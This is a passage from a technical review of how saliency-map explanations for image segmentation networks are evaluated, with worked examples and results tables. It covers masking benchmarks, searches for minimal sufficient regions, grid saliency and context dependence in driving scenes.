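Segmentation makes this worse. If a map follows an object's outline, the mask has the shape of the object, and the new network can learn to label a pedestrian-shaped hole as a pedestrian. The tester also has to choose which class's map to mask with, since one street scene has a map for each class. Comparing four saliency methods at five levels of masking would take a lot of computation, because it requires 20 rounds of training. ROAR also rates a method over a whole data set, so it can't show whether the map for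 one frame is right, which is what an accident investigator needs to know.

Filling the masked areas with realistic content also avoids strange-looking masks, without retraining. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu et al. (2026) do this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They report significantly different evaluations of saliency methods from those of earlier tests, and consider their own more reliable. At the least, this means that the choice of filling can affect which method appears best. But a generator trained on many street images may fill the gap beside a pavement with another hedge, and then the score won't fall even if the original hedge was essential to the prediction.

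### A benchmark for segmentation networks

Most masking tests use classifiers. Sakib and colleagues built theirs for segmentation, with no retraining. The user chooses a class $c$ and a region $M$, and the quantity to explain is the average probability of the class over the region:

$$s_c(x, M) = \frac{\sum_{(u,v) \in M} p_c(x)_{uv}}{|M|},$$

where $x$ is the image and $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the region. They then take the fifth of the region's pixels that the map ranks highest, $S_t$, and replace them with a mean value. Writing $x \setminus S_t$ for the altered image, the target deletion drop is

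$$\mathrm{TDD} = \frac{s_c(x, M) - s_c(x \setminus S_t, M)}{s_c(x, M)}.$$

The off-target deletion drop, ODD, has the same formula, but masks $S_o$, the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels outside the region. Leakage is the ratio of the two, ignoring their signs:

$$\mathrm{LeakAbs} = \frac{|\mathrm{ODD}|}{|\mathrm{TDD}|}.$$

(The original formulas add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

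For example, suppose the patch of pavement has an average vegetation probability of 0.55. Masking the top fifth of the patch lowers it to 0.44, so the target deletion drop is 0.2. Masking the top fifth of the rest of the scene, including the hedge, lowers it to 0.33, which gives an off-target drop of 0.4 and a leakage of 2. Sakib and colleagues count high leakage as a fault, although here the hedge may have helped cause the error.

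They used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and from SBD, a set of outlined objects that draws on the same collection, and shrank them to 224×224 pixels. The three pretrained networks were DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP, none of which is a U-Net. In each image, the region was the true outline of the most common foreground class. The benchmark compares four methods:

- Seg-Grad-CAM, with its averaged gradients.
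- Element-wise weighting, which stands in for Seg-XRes-CAM but leaves out the pooling.
- Region masking, which covers one cell of a fixed grid at a time and records how far $s_c$ falls.
- Dual-Evidence Attribution, the researchers' own combination of element-wise weighting and region masking.

The combined map is

$$A_f = \alpha A_g (1 + \beta A_r) + (1 - \alpha) A_r,$$

where $A_g$ is the element-wise map, $A_r$ is the region-masking map, and both run from 0 to 1. With the default settings, $\alpha = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0.35$, a pixel that only the gradient highlights gets 0.65, one that only region masking highlights gets 0.35, and one that both highlight gets about 1.23. Agreement therefore earns a bonus of about 0.23 over the sum of the two.

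The next table gives averages and standard deviations over 11 runs on SBD and six on VOC. Stability is the average correlation between an image's saliency map and the map of a slightly altered copy, made by adding noise, changing the brightness or contrast, blurring, or flipping horizontally.

| | Element-wise weighting | Region masking |
|---|---|---|
| Target deletion drop, SBD | 0.223 ± 0.027 | 0.453 ± 0.021 |
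| Target deletion drop, VOC | 0.287 ± 0.048 | 0.522 ± 0.050 |
| Absolute off-target drop, SBD | 0.268 ± 0.302 | 0.177 ± 0.125 |
| Absolute off-target drop, VOC | 0.982 ± 1.23 | 0.249 ± 0.184 |
| Stability, SBD | 0.978 ± 0.004 | 0.827 ± 0.010 |
| Stability, VOC | 0.978 ± 0.003 | 0.821 ± 0.001 |

Region masking has the largest target deletion drop and the smallest off-target drop of the four methods. Element-wise weighting is the most stable and the fastest. The combined method falls between the two. It outperformed element-wise weighting on deletion in all 17 runs and Seg-Grad-CAM in all 15 runs that included both.

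Region masking had an advantage on the deletion test, however. It builds its map much as the test evaluates it, by covering parts of the image and measuring the fall in $s_c$, so it ought to win. The combined method shares this advantage because it includes the region-masking map. The result is still useful because engineers want to know the effect of removing evidence, and the gap shows how much of that effect the gradients miss. But it would be more convincing if region masking also won under a different kind of alteration, such as realistic filling.

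Element-wise weighting achieved a drop of 0.223 on SBD, but the score $s_c$ averages over the whole region, including the masked fifth. If the network stopped recognizing the object only at the masked pixels, the score would fall by about 0.2, whichever pixels the map had picked. A random ranking would show how much of the drop any map could achieve, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

The strangest number in the table is the off-target drop of 0.982 on VOC. Sakib and colleagues attribute it to an effect specific to DeepLabV3, which had a value of about 2.565, compared with about 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so a genuine drop can't exceed 1. DeepLabV3 could average 2.565 only if masking the surroundings made it much more confident in some images. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, the drop is −4, which counts as 4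 because the formula takes the absolute value. Such large values come from images where the network hardly recognized the object before masking, and a few of them can dominate an average.

Insertion reverses much of the ranking. Here the tester starts from a uniform image and restores the top fifth of the region's pixels.

| Insertion gain | SBD | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
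| Element-wise weighting | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
| Region masking | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |
| Combined method | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |

Seg-Grad-CAM ranks first on both data sets, and region masking ranks last. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to insertion favouring broader maps. Every method restores a fifth of the region, so broader maps can't benefit from restoring more pixels. Smooth maps may instead benefit from selecting connected patches, which may be easier to recognize than scattered pixels. Region masking's poor result may also reflect the difference between necessary and sufficient evidence. It scores each cell by the loss from removing that cell alone, which doesn't measure how much the cell would contribute in an otherwise empty image.

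Sakib and colleagues ran no significance tests, and describe their findings as strong trends. Some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On SBD, Seg-Grad-CAM beats element-wise weighting on insertion by 0.055, but both standard deviations are close to 0.2. The runs also aren't independent. The six on VOC use three networks with two random seeds each, and the 11 on SBD include two DeepLabV3 runs with altered settings. This hardly affects the large difference in deletion between element-wise weighting and region masking, but a close ranking on VOC is based on only three networks.

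Region masking's coarse grid is another weakness for driving. Sakib and colleagues found that the fixed cells can miss thin structures, which in a street would include poles and perhaps a distant pedestrian's legs. A finer grid would help, but each cell requires another run of the network, and the default grid already has at least 196 cells.

### How much of the image stays visible

Kim and colleagues tested Extended-CAM, their smoothed element-wise method, by multiplying each image by its map, which kept the highlighted areas visible and darkened the rest. They then measured how much confidence a VGG-16 classifier lost on PASCAL VOC 2007. A smaller loss counts as better. They also counted the images where confidence rose, reasoning that a good mask removes distractions.

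They note that their maps tended to cover more of the image than the others, so they repeated the test with a fixed area, keeping the most salient half of the pixels in every image.

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Extended-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, area free | 46.56% | 36.84% | 21.89% |
| Average drop, area fixed | 47.94% | 45.60% | 39.86% |
| Images with higher confidence, area free | 13.42% | 17.05% | 28.72% |
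| Images with higher confidence, area fixed | 16.39% | 15.10% | 20.72% |

Extended-CAM beat Grad-CAM by almost 25 percentage points when the visible area could vary, but by only about eight when half the image had to be hidden. Grad-CAM's result barely changed between the two tests, while Extended-CAM's got much worse. So roughly two thirds of Extended-CAM's original advantage probably came from leaving more of the image visible rather than from choosing better pixels. However, one test dims pixels gradually and the other removes them completely, which may also explain part of the change.

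The remaining eight points are better evidence that Extended-CAM ranks pixels well, at least for this classifier. Some of those points may still come from smoothness, since the element-wise map beat Grad-CAM only after Kim and colleagues had smoothed it. Grad-CAM++, a variant that derives its channel coefficients differently, raised confidence in more images than Grad-CAM when the area could vary, but in fewer when the area was fixed.

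The small masking test of Seg-XRes-CAM had the same problem, since max pooling preserved more of the prediction but also kept more of the image. Hasany and colleagues draw on two measures for their later method, MiSuRe. Mullan and Sonka proposed both for segmentation in 2022. The first is how much of the original segmentation survives when the network is given only the highlighted area, and the second is the percentage of the image that area covers. If two maps preserve the segmentation equally well, one that keeps 10% of the image is better than one that keeps 60%. When one map keeps less of the image and also preserves less of the segmentation, the two measures alone don't determine which is better.

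### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

One can search directly for a small region that preserves the prediction, instead of computing a heatmap and testing it afterwards. MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", does this for segmentation networks in two stages.

In the first stage, MiSuRe keeps only the pixels that the network assigned to the chosen class and sets everything else to zero. It runs the network on this masked image and compares the new segmentation with the original, using the Dice score. If the score is above 0.9, the region is sufficient. If not, MiSuRe expands the region slightly and tries again.

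The second stage prunes the region. It adjusts a mask with continuous values to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda \times \text{average mask value} + \gamma \times \text{roughness} + (1 - \text{Dice}).$$

The first term penalizes large regions, the second ragged ones, and the third any loss of the original segmentation. The grid saliency method of Hoyer and colleagues searches only the object's surroundings, but MiSuRe can also remove parts of the object. MiSuRe also works with any network architecture and doesn't require choosing a layer. Hasany and colleagues consider the usual choice, the bottleneck, hard to justify.

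MiSuRe explains all the pixels of a class together, which can hide the error an engineer is looking for. Suppose the network labels 1,000 pixels as vegetation, 900 of hedge and 100 of the mislabelled pavement. When everything outside a candidate region is blacked out, the network still recognizes the hedge but no longer mislabels the pavement. The Dice score between the two predictions is 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 900), or about 0.95, so MiSuRe accepts the region even though the error has disappeared.

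An engineer could avoid this by starting from the mislabelled patch alone and calculating the Dice score only there. If the patch keeps its wrong label when everything else is blacked out, its surface was enough to cause the error. If the wrong label returns only after several expansions, when the visible area reaches the hedge, then the hedge or something near it was necessary. However, the search always grows outwards from the object, so it includes everything between the patch and a distant cue before reaching the cue, and the pruning stage then has to remove what lies between.

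In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present a similar search called SEAMS. They prefer it to gradients, which measure sensitivity, because a sensitive pixel may still be dispensable if the same information appears elsewhere in the image. SEAMS looks for a compact mask that keeps a chosen output close to its original value. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations, and the mask differs depending on which is preserved.

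SEAMS also replaces the removed pixels more carefully than MiSuRe does, using a mix of a heavily blurred copy of the image and a distorted copy made by warping, flipping and recolouring the original. The distorted copy is meant to stop the network from relying on leftover textures and colours. The search takes 2,000 steps per image, and at each step SEAMS shifts, crops or otherwise disturbs the mixed image so that the mask doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

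Even so, a region is sufficient only in combination with the blurred copy that fills the rest of the image, and Trędowicz and colleagues say that they mean sufficient within this composite image. In a street scene, the blurred copy would still show a grey band at the bottom and a bright one at the top. If a network uses this layout to recognize the road, SEAMS could leave the layout out of its mask because the blur already supplies it.

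Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on classifiers and general-purpose image encoders. In principle, one could apply it to a segmentation network by preserving the logits of a region, but the region would have to move with the image whenever the method shifts or rotates it. They also found that networks of different designs often relied on different regions of the same image, although the masks preserved the outputs about equally well. Developers who replace a car's network would therefore have to repeat the analysis, even if the new network labels the scene the same way.

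A network may also have more than one smallest sufficient region. In the first row of the table with the surface and the hedge, either one is sufficient by itself, so a search could correctly return the surface without revealing the hedge. SEAMS masks are stable when the search starts from different random values, which shows that it tends to find the same region but doesn't rule out other regions that would also work.

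### Four methods on street images

Few comparisons of saliency methods use driving scenes. *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision* (Mastroianni and Sager-Müller, 2024) compared four methods on Cityscapes images from Zurich, using networks pretrained on everyday photographs. These networks did not segment the scenes well. On 122 images, DeepLabV3 reached an IoU of 0.633 for cars, 0.232 for people and 0.017 for buses, so the comparison covers only cars and people.

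Of the four methods, Grad-CAM and the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues use gradients. Feature ablation instead replaces parts of the image and records how the output changes, while LIME removes many combinations of regions to work out which ones matter. Each cell of the table gives the number for cars first, then the number for people.

| | Grad-CAM | Gradient | Feature ablation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
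| Runtime in seconds (lower is better) | 4 | 18 | 117 | 144 |
| Change with brightness (lower is better) | 0.043 / 0.022 | 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.199 / 0.351 | 0.194 / 0.389 |
| Overlap with the object, less false positives (higher is better) | 0.446 / 0.191 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.850 / 0.306 | 0.850 / 0.306 |
| Concentration of the map (higher is better) | 0.302 / 0.242 | 0.793 / 0.722 | 0.258 / 0.159 | 0.327 / 0.128 |

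Grad-CAM is the fastest method, the gradient map is the steadiest and most concentrated, and feature ablation and LIME tie for first on overlap. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller chose Grad-CAM as the best method overall, partly because its heatmap was easy to interpret, and dropped the gradient map because they could learn almost nothing from its heatmap. Grad-CAM came first only on speed, so their choice depended on how much weight they gave each of the four measures.

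None of these measures shows whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction, because the comparison includes no deletion or insertion test. The overlap score measures how well the map matches the object's true outline, and Jacovi and Goldberg reject such agreement as a test of faithfulness. Somani (2025) adds in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that explanations often highlight only part of an object, while the outline covers all of it. A map that correctly showed that a network recognized cars by their wheels would score lower for leaving out the doors.

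The brightness measure is also limited because it compares only the average value of a map before and after the change, so a heatmap could move from the car to the sky without affecting the result. It also favours maps that are mostly dark, because an average near zero has little room to change. This may partly explain why the gradient map, the most concentrated of the four, is also the steadiest.

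### Different measures, different winners

These studies do not rank the methods consistently. In both the benchmark by Sakib and colleagues and the street comparison, gradient methods were faster and more stable than methods that remove parts of the image. Beyond that, the best method depends on the measure. Region masking came first on deletion and last on insertion in the same benchmark, on the same images and networks. Extended-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM shrank by two thirds when the visible area was held constant. Results from masking tests can also conflict with those from randomisation tests, as they did for Guided Backpropagation.

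Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because stability and deletion measure different properties, and even deletion and insertion should disagree when a network has redundant evidence. Averaging the measures into one score loses this information. Differences caused by mask size or the choice of filling reflect the test more than the map. A tester can reduce them by keeping the masked area constant, trying several fillings and including a random ranking for comparison.

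An engineer investigating a single error may not need to decide which method is best. Once any map has highlighted the hedge, the engineer can fill in a row of the table for the pavement patch by running the network four times, with both the hedge and the pavement's surface visible, with only the hedge, with only the surface, and with neither. Repeating the runs with a different filling would show whether the grey filling itself affected the prediction.

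## Experiments on context: when the evidence lies outside the object

Running the network with and without the hedge works only if the engineer already suspects the hedge. Many other things in a street scene might affect the label of a piece of pavement, and some of them are reasonable evidence. A rider is a person on a bicycle or motorbike, so a network needs information from outside the person to tell a rider from a pedestrian. A strip of grey concrete may be road or pavement depending on what is next to it. Designers therefore build segmentation networks to gather context. *Backbone Matters* (2026), a comparison of networks on driving scenes, describes several such designs, including PSPNet, which pools its activations at multiple scales.

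Context becomes dangerous when a network depends on it so heavily that it fails wherever the usual surroundings are missing.

### Removing cars from photographs

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured this dependence by editing photographs. They used ADE20K, a collection of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes rather than driving footage, and a segmentation network called UperNet. They cut an object out along its hand-drawn outline, filled the hole with plausible background, and compared the network's labels for the rest of the picture before and after. For a class $c$ and a removed object $d$, their measure is

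$$AR(c, d) = \frac{\text{images where removing } d \text{ changes the IoU of } c \text{ by at least } \alpha}{\text{images that contain both } c \text{ and } d},$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed threshold. Removing cars affected the road in 21% of cases and the pavement in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the road as pavement once the car had gone.

The measure includes improvements as well as losses, although most of the changes Shetty and colleagues found were losses. The pavement's IoU hardly changed in nearly four fifths of cases, so their statement that pavement segmentation "relies heavily" on cars is a little strong, but a larger change in about one case in five is still a lot for a vehicle.

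The filling itself might have disturbed the network. To check this, Shetty and colleagues flipped the removal mask horizontally, so that they erased and refilled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the car in place. In the examples they show, the labels stayed virtually the same. For most pairs of classes, removing one also had little or no effect on the segmentation of the other, which would be surprising if the editing itself caused the changes.

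They also compared unedited photographs with and without cars, using the original network and one that they had trained on edited images as well.

| IoU | Road, cars present | Road, no cars | Pavement, cars present | Pavement, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Also trained on edited images | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The missing cars may not explain all of the drop from 0.67 to 0.40. The 149 photographs without cars show different places from the 258 with cars, and their pavements may be harder to recognize. The removal experiment is better evidence because it compares the same photograph with and without an object. Before the extra training, removing an object affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the pavement in 22%. The training reduced these shares to 9% and 14%, with no loss of overall accuracy.

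### Searching for the context that matters

Object removal tests one suspect at a time. Grid saliency, the method of Hoyer and colleagues, searches all the surroundings at once for the smallest part that keeps a label in place. The user chooses a class $c$ and a region $M$, such as the mislabelled patch of pavement. The method leaves the region visible and replaces everything else with a constant colour. It then lays a coarse grid over the image and gives each cell a visibility $V_{ij}$ between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). If $x$ is the original image and $x_V$ the partly hidden one, the search looks for the grid that minimises

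$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} V_{ij} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(r,s) \in M} \max\left(p^c_{rs}(x) - p^c_{rs}(x_V),\, 0\right).$$

The first term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every visible cell. The second is the average drop in probability across the region's pixels, compared with the original image. The search starts with every cell at 0.5 and follows the gradient for 80 or 100 steps, setting values below 0.2 to zero as it goes. The final grid, enlarged to the size of the image, is the saliency map.

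For example, suppose the patch has a vegetation probability of 0.55 in the full scene and 0.15 when everything else is grey. With a 4×4 grid and a price of 0.05 per cell, the search might weigh these options:

| Visible besides the patch | Cells | Price | Lost probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hedge | 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.20** |
| Hedge and parked car | 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
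| Whole scene | 15 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The map would highlight the hedge. If the patch had kept its probability of 0.55 on the grey background, the best map would have been empty. Hoyer and colleagues regard an empty map as a valid answer, since it means that the object needs no context. Context may still have an effect, however, because the formula ignores any rise in probability, so the method can't find surroundings that count against the label.

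The penalty for revealing cells also limits what the method can find. For street scenes, Hoyer and colleagues used 512 cells and a penalty of 0.01 for each one revealed. Since the lost probability can't exceed 1, revealing more than 100 cells would always add more penalty than the probability it recovered. The method can reveal a compact cue such as a bicycle, but it may miss a cue spread over the whole frame, such as the general layout of a street.

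Hoyer and colleagues also adapted three gradient methods to the same question: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 25 noisy copies of the image; and integrated gradients, here without the usual multiplication by the image. For each method, they took the gradient of the region's average score with respect to the pixels, ignored its sign, and discarded everything inside the object. They then averaged the maps over the same coarse grid to make the comparison fair.

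### A planted bias with a known answer

In real street scenes, nobody knows for certain which context a network uses. Hoyer and colleagues therefore built a data set in which they controlled the context. Each 64×64-pixel image shows a handwritten digit filled with one texture. The background has a second texture in its upper half and a third in its lower half. A U-Net has to outline the digit and name it.

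In the unbiased version, every texture is equally likely with every digit. In the strongly biased version, one texture appears in a randomly chosen half of the background, always with a certain digit and never with any other. In the weakly biased version, the texture always appears with that digit but also appears with others. Each of the 50 digit-texture pairs has its own training set.

Hoyer and colleagues first checked that the networks had learned the bias, because a blank map might be correct for a network that had not. On unbiased images, the IoU of the affected digit fell clearly, and it fell further after training with the strong bias.

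They then tested the saliency methods on detection and localization. Detection is the average value of the map outside the digit, which should be high for the biased digit and low for the others. Localization is the share of the importance outside the digit that falls in the half with the planted texture, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| | Detection | Localization |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Unreliable | About 0.5 |
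| SmoothGrad | Unreliable | About 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | High for the biased digit, but also for others | About 0.5 |
| Grid saliency | High for the biased digit only | Above 0.9 |

The results for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad depended heavily on which texture carried the bias. With some textures, their maps showed more saliency in the wrong half. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of gradients to fine patterns. Grid saliency gave similar results with three encoders.

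This is stronger evidence than most of the masking tests provide, because the correct answer comes from the training data. But the task suits grid saliency well, because the planted cue fills half the image and a 4×4 grid is fine enough to separate the halves.

After training with a bias for the digit 9, the networks also got worse at recognizing the digit 4, probably because the planted texture made a 4 look like a 9. Grid saliency did not show this drop, because the texture counted against the correct label.

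### What the method found in street scenes

Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, using a DeepLabv3+ network. For each object, they added up the saliency on each class in its surroundings. As a baseline, they counted the classes in a band around the object's outline. For riders, the maps gave more weight to bicycles than the baseline did, and less to road, vegetation and buildings. For cars, the saliency was concentrated on road, pavement and other cars.

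The maps also differed between correct and wrong labels.

| | Images | Saliency on bicycles | Saliency on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider labelled as rider | 160 | 22% | 11% |
| Rider labelled as person | 67 | 10% | 24% |
| Person labelled as person | 217 | 3% | 22% |
| Person labelled as rider | 45 | 18% | 13% |

The table doesn't establish that a nearby bicycle makes the network mistake a pedestrian for a rider, because it doesn't show how often a bicycle was nearby in each group. Riders whose bicycles are hidden behind a car may be both harder to recognize and less likely to have saliency on a bicycle, regardless of how the network uses visible bicycles. The same doubt applies to poles mislabelled as vegetation, where 63% of the saliency fell on vegetation, because many of those poles probably stood in front of trees.

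Hoyer and colleagues also excluded many objects, including those with empty maps and those for which the search could not restore the label's probability to within 0.1 of its original value. The percentages therefore describe only objects that needed some context and for which a limited amount was enough. For the general statistics, they also required each object to cover at least 10,000 pixels, which excluded most distant pedestrians and left only 39 images with riders and 16 with motorcycles.

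In the most convincing example, which comes from a different set of photographs, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and grid saliency highlighted the surroundings. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly. In another example, the network labelled a pedestrian's arms, head and shoulders as a rider, and the map highlighted the arms and the handles of a pushchair. The handles look a little like a bicycle's, which could plausibly explain the error, and an engineer could test this by painting them out.

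### Is importance outside the object a fault?

Several measures treat the kind of result that grid saliency looks for as an error. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, score a saliency map by the share of its total value that lies on the object:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}},$$

where $L$ is the map and $D$ is 1 inside the object's outline, widened by four pixels, and 0 elsewhere. If 40% of a rider's map lies on the person and 60% on the bicycle, the map scores 40%.

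Raatikainen and Rahtu tested six saliency methods on four image classifiers and scored the maps by the share of importance inside the object. The best score was 30.6%, so most of the importance always lay outside it. The maps might be wrong, the classifiers might use context, or enlarging a coarse map might have spread its values past the object's edge. The score can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure how the network responds to a change in the image. A good segmentation network's logit map would score close to 100% once its negative values were clipped, even though it only repeats the label.

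The leakage measure of Sakib and colleagues does check the network's response, but they call a large effect from outside the object "undesired sensitivity". If masking the hedge changes the pavement's label, and masking a random area of the same size doesn't, then the network used the hedge and the map correctly highlighted it. The sensitivity may be undesirable in the network, but under this measure it counts against the map.

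Penalising a saliency map for marking pixels outside the object makes sense when those pixels can't have influenced the label. Seg-Grad-CAM, for example, can highlight places beyond the explained pixel's receptive field, and those highlights are certainly wrong. The penalty also makes sense when the data were built so that the surroundings carry no information, as with the unbiased digits, provided the network has learned to ignore the surroundings. Developers can also reasonably require a network to recognise a pavement without cars, but they should then test it by removing the cars. If they choose a saliency method because its maps stay inside the object, they may choose the one least able to reveal that the network still relies on cars.

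All street data link objects to their surroundings, so grid saliency starts from the better assumption when networks are trained on them. A highlight outside the object may reflect real context, which an engineer can test by removing what the map highlights. If the label changes, and a control edit does not change it, the map has found real context. If the label stays the same, the highlight may be wrong, or other evidence may have been enough to preserve the label.

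### Shortcuts hidden inside the object

A saliency map can highlight only the object even when the evidence came from elsewhere. In a bottleneck map, for example, evidence from the hedge can appear on the pavement, because each deep activation draws on a wide window of the image. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), a study of networks that search for matching objects in photographs, describes the same effect in the deep layers of one convolutional network, where the features at an object's position already contain information from its surroundings.

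Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, showed how relying on the background can go wrong in segmentation. They pasted land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, and trained U-Nets to outline each bird and name its type. Bird and background were unrelated in one training set and matched in 95% of images in the other. The test set contained equal numbers of all four combinations.

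| Share of the birds' pixels | Unrelated | 95% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.6% | 83.4% |
| Labelled as the other type of bird | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Labelled as background | 2.6% | 4.0% |

The network trained on matched backgrounds still found most of the bird but misclassified it more than twice as often. An engineer who looked only at the outline would notice little wrong. These figures are for a ResNet-50 encoder with standard training.

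Achara and colleagues then averaged the encoder's activations over the bird's pixels. After training on matched backgrounds, a simple linear classifier could predict from a few components of these averages whether the bird was on land or water. They did not compute saliency maps, but their result implies that a class activation map of this layer could be bright only on the bird, and get an excellent score in the Weighting Game, even though the bright activations partly encoded the water.

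Even when the test images showed the birds against a uniform colour, the networks trained on matched backgrounds still confused the two types somewhat more often. They had apparently learned less about the birds themselves. A saliency map of a single image cannot show what a network failed to learn, so developers also need test images with unusual combinations of object and surroundings.

### From planted biases to the road

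Tests with planted biases are most informative when a method fails. If a gradient map fails to locate the half of a 64×64 image containing the texture that the network depends on, there is little reason to trust it to identify relevant context, such as a hedge, in a crowded street. Success is weaker evidence because the textures provide one strong cue with a sharp boundary. A pavement may have kerbs, parked cars, shopfronts and pedestrians beside it, any of which could be enough to support the network's prediction, and grid saliency might then return only one of them.

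The effect also seems weaker in real photographs. Achara and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, chosen so that cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. With the same encoder and training method, the share of pixels labelled as the wrong animal rose only from 8.4% to 11.6%. The share fell in two of the eight combinations of encoder and training method they tried. They acknowledge that the test is deliberately simple, with only two classes and two contexts.

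Recent work has often studied context in detectors and classifiers rather than segmentation networks. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects from everyday photographs on backgrounds from other places, and five detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects than on the original images. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025) describes a test closer to driving, which places objects from Cityscapes and a synthetic driving dataset on random backgrounds to check whether a detector still finds a car without a road. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) paired four types of vehicle with urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Vehicle classifiers trained with most standard methods failed almost completely.

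These results make it likely that driving segmentation networks depend on context too, but they don't show how much, because a detector that misses an object entirely fails differently from a segmentation network that outlines it but mislabels it. *ContextShift* also suggests caution about grid saliency's constant colour fill. On average, the detectors missed 13% more objects on a plain background and 32% more on smooth random noise. Neither background contained any meaningful context, so the choice of filling itself affects the results.

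A better test of saliency methods would plant a bias in real driving images. A developer could train one network on streets where pavements always have parked cars beside them and another on a balanced set of streets, then remove the cars from test images as Shetty and colleagues did. Where removing the cars changed the pavement's label but removing the area under a flipped mask did not, a faithful map for that pavement should highlight the cars in the original image.

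## Reading a prediction from the last layer's activations and weights

Saliency maps trace a prediction back to places in the image, and this tracing can introduce many errors. An engineer can instead stop at the last layer and list each channel's exact contribution to a pixel's logit, which is the channel's activation times its weight for the class. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues turned to activations and weights after rejecting the existing saliency maps as a way to compare driving networks.

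For example, suppose a network without biases has two channels and has to label a grey pixel as road or pavement.

| | Activation | Road weight | Added to road | Pavement weight | Added to pavement | Road minus pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Logit | | | **1.8** | | **1.9** | **−0.1** |

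The network labels the pixel as pavement by a small margin, and without channel 2 it would have labelled it as road. Channel 1 supplies most of the pavement logit but adds even more to the road logit, so an engineer who looked only at the pavement logit would wrongly name channel 1 as the reason for the label.

### Why only differences between classes count

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, as *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) shows by writing out when one class beats another. For classes $c$ and $d$, the margin at a pixel is

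$$y^c_{rs} - y^d_{rs} = \sum_k (w^c_k - w^d_k)\, A_k(r,s) + b^c - b^d.$$

Each term changes the odds of road against pavement. A difference of 0.4 multiplies them by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49, and a difference of −0.5 multiplies them by about 0.61.

A channel's contribution to a single logit can change without affecting the prediction. Adding 1 to channel 2's weight for both classes changes its weights to 0.8 and 1.3 and the logits to 2.8 and 2.9, but the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. Channel 2 now adds 0.8 to the road logit, whereas before it subtracted 0.2. Whether a channel supports road therefore depends on which class road is compared with. The differences between the two classes' contributions, +0.4 and −0.5, are the same in both versions.

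Research on image classifiers has moved in this direction for some years. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM from the question "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?". With more than two classes, an engineer can compare the winner with each rival in turn, or use a formula that Wang and Wang published in 2022. It takes the explanation $\phi^t$ of the chosen class and subtracts those of the other classes, giving more weight to the stronger rivals:

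$$\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp(y^s)}{\sum_{k \neq t} \exp(y^k)}.$$

For most gradient methods, the result is proportional to an explanation of the softmax probability rather than the logit. If road is the only likely alternative to pavement, road's $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the formula reduces to a subtraction.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. They slightly changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction that each explanation indicated. Changes based on explanations of a single logit raised that logit, whereas changes based on contrastive explanations raised the probability and the accuracy. They also tested a classifier of bird species on images where the second most probable species had a probability above 10%. On average, this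 runner-up had 28.8% of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the areas that Grad-CAM marked as support for the runner-up raised its share to 46.1%. Doing the same with the contrastive version of Grad-CAM raised it to 75.9%, so the contrastive map was better at finding the areas that distinguish the runner-up from the top species. Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, which they attributed to missing details about how Wang and Wang had drawn them.

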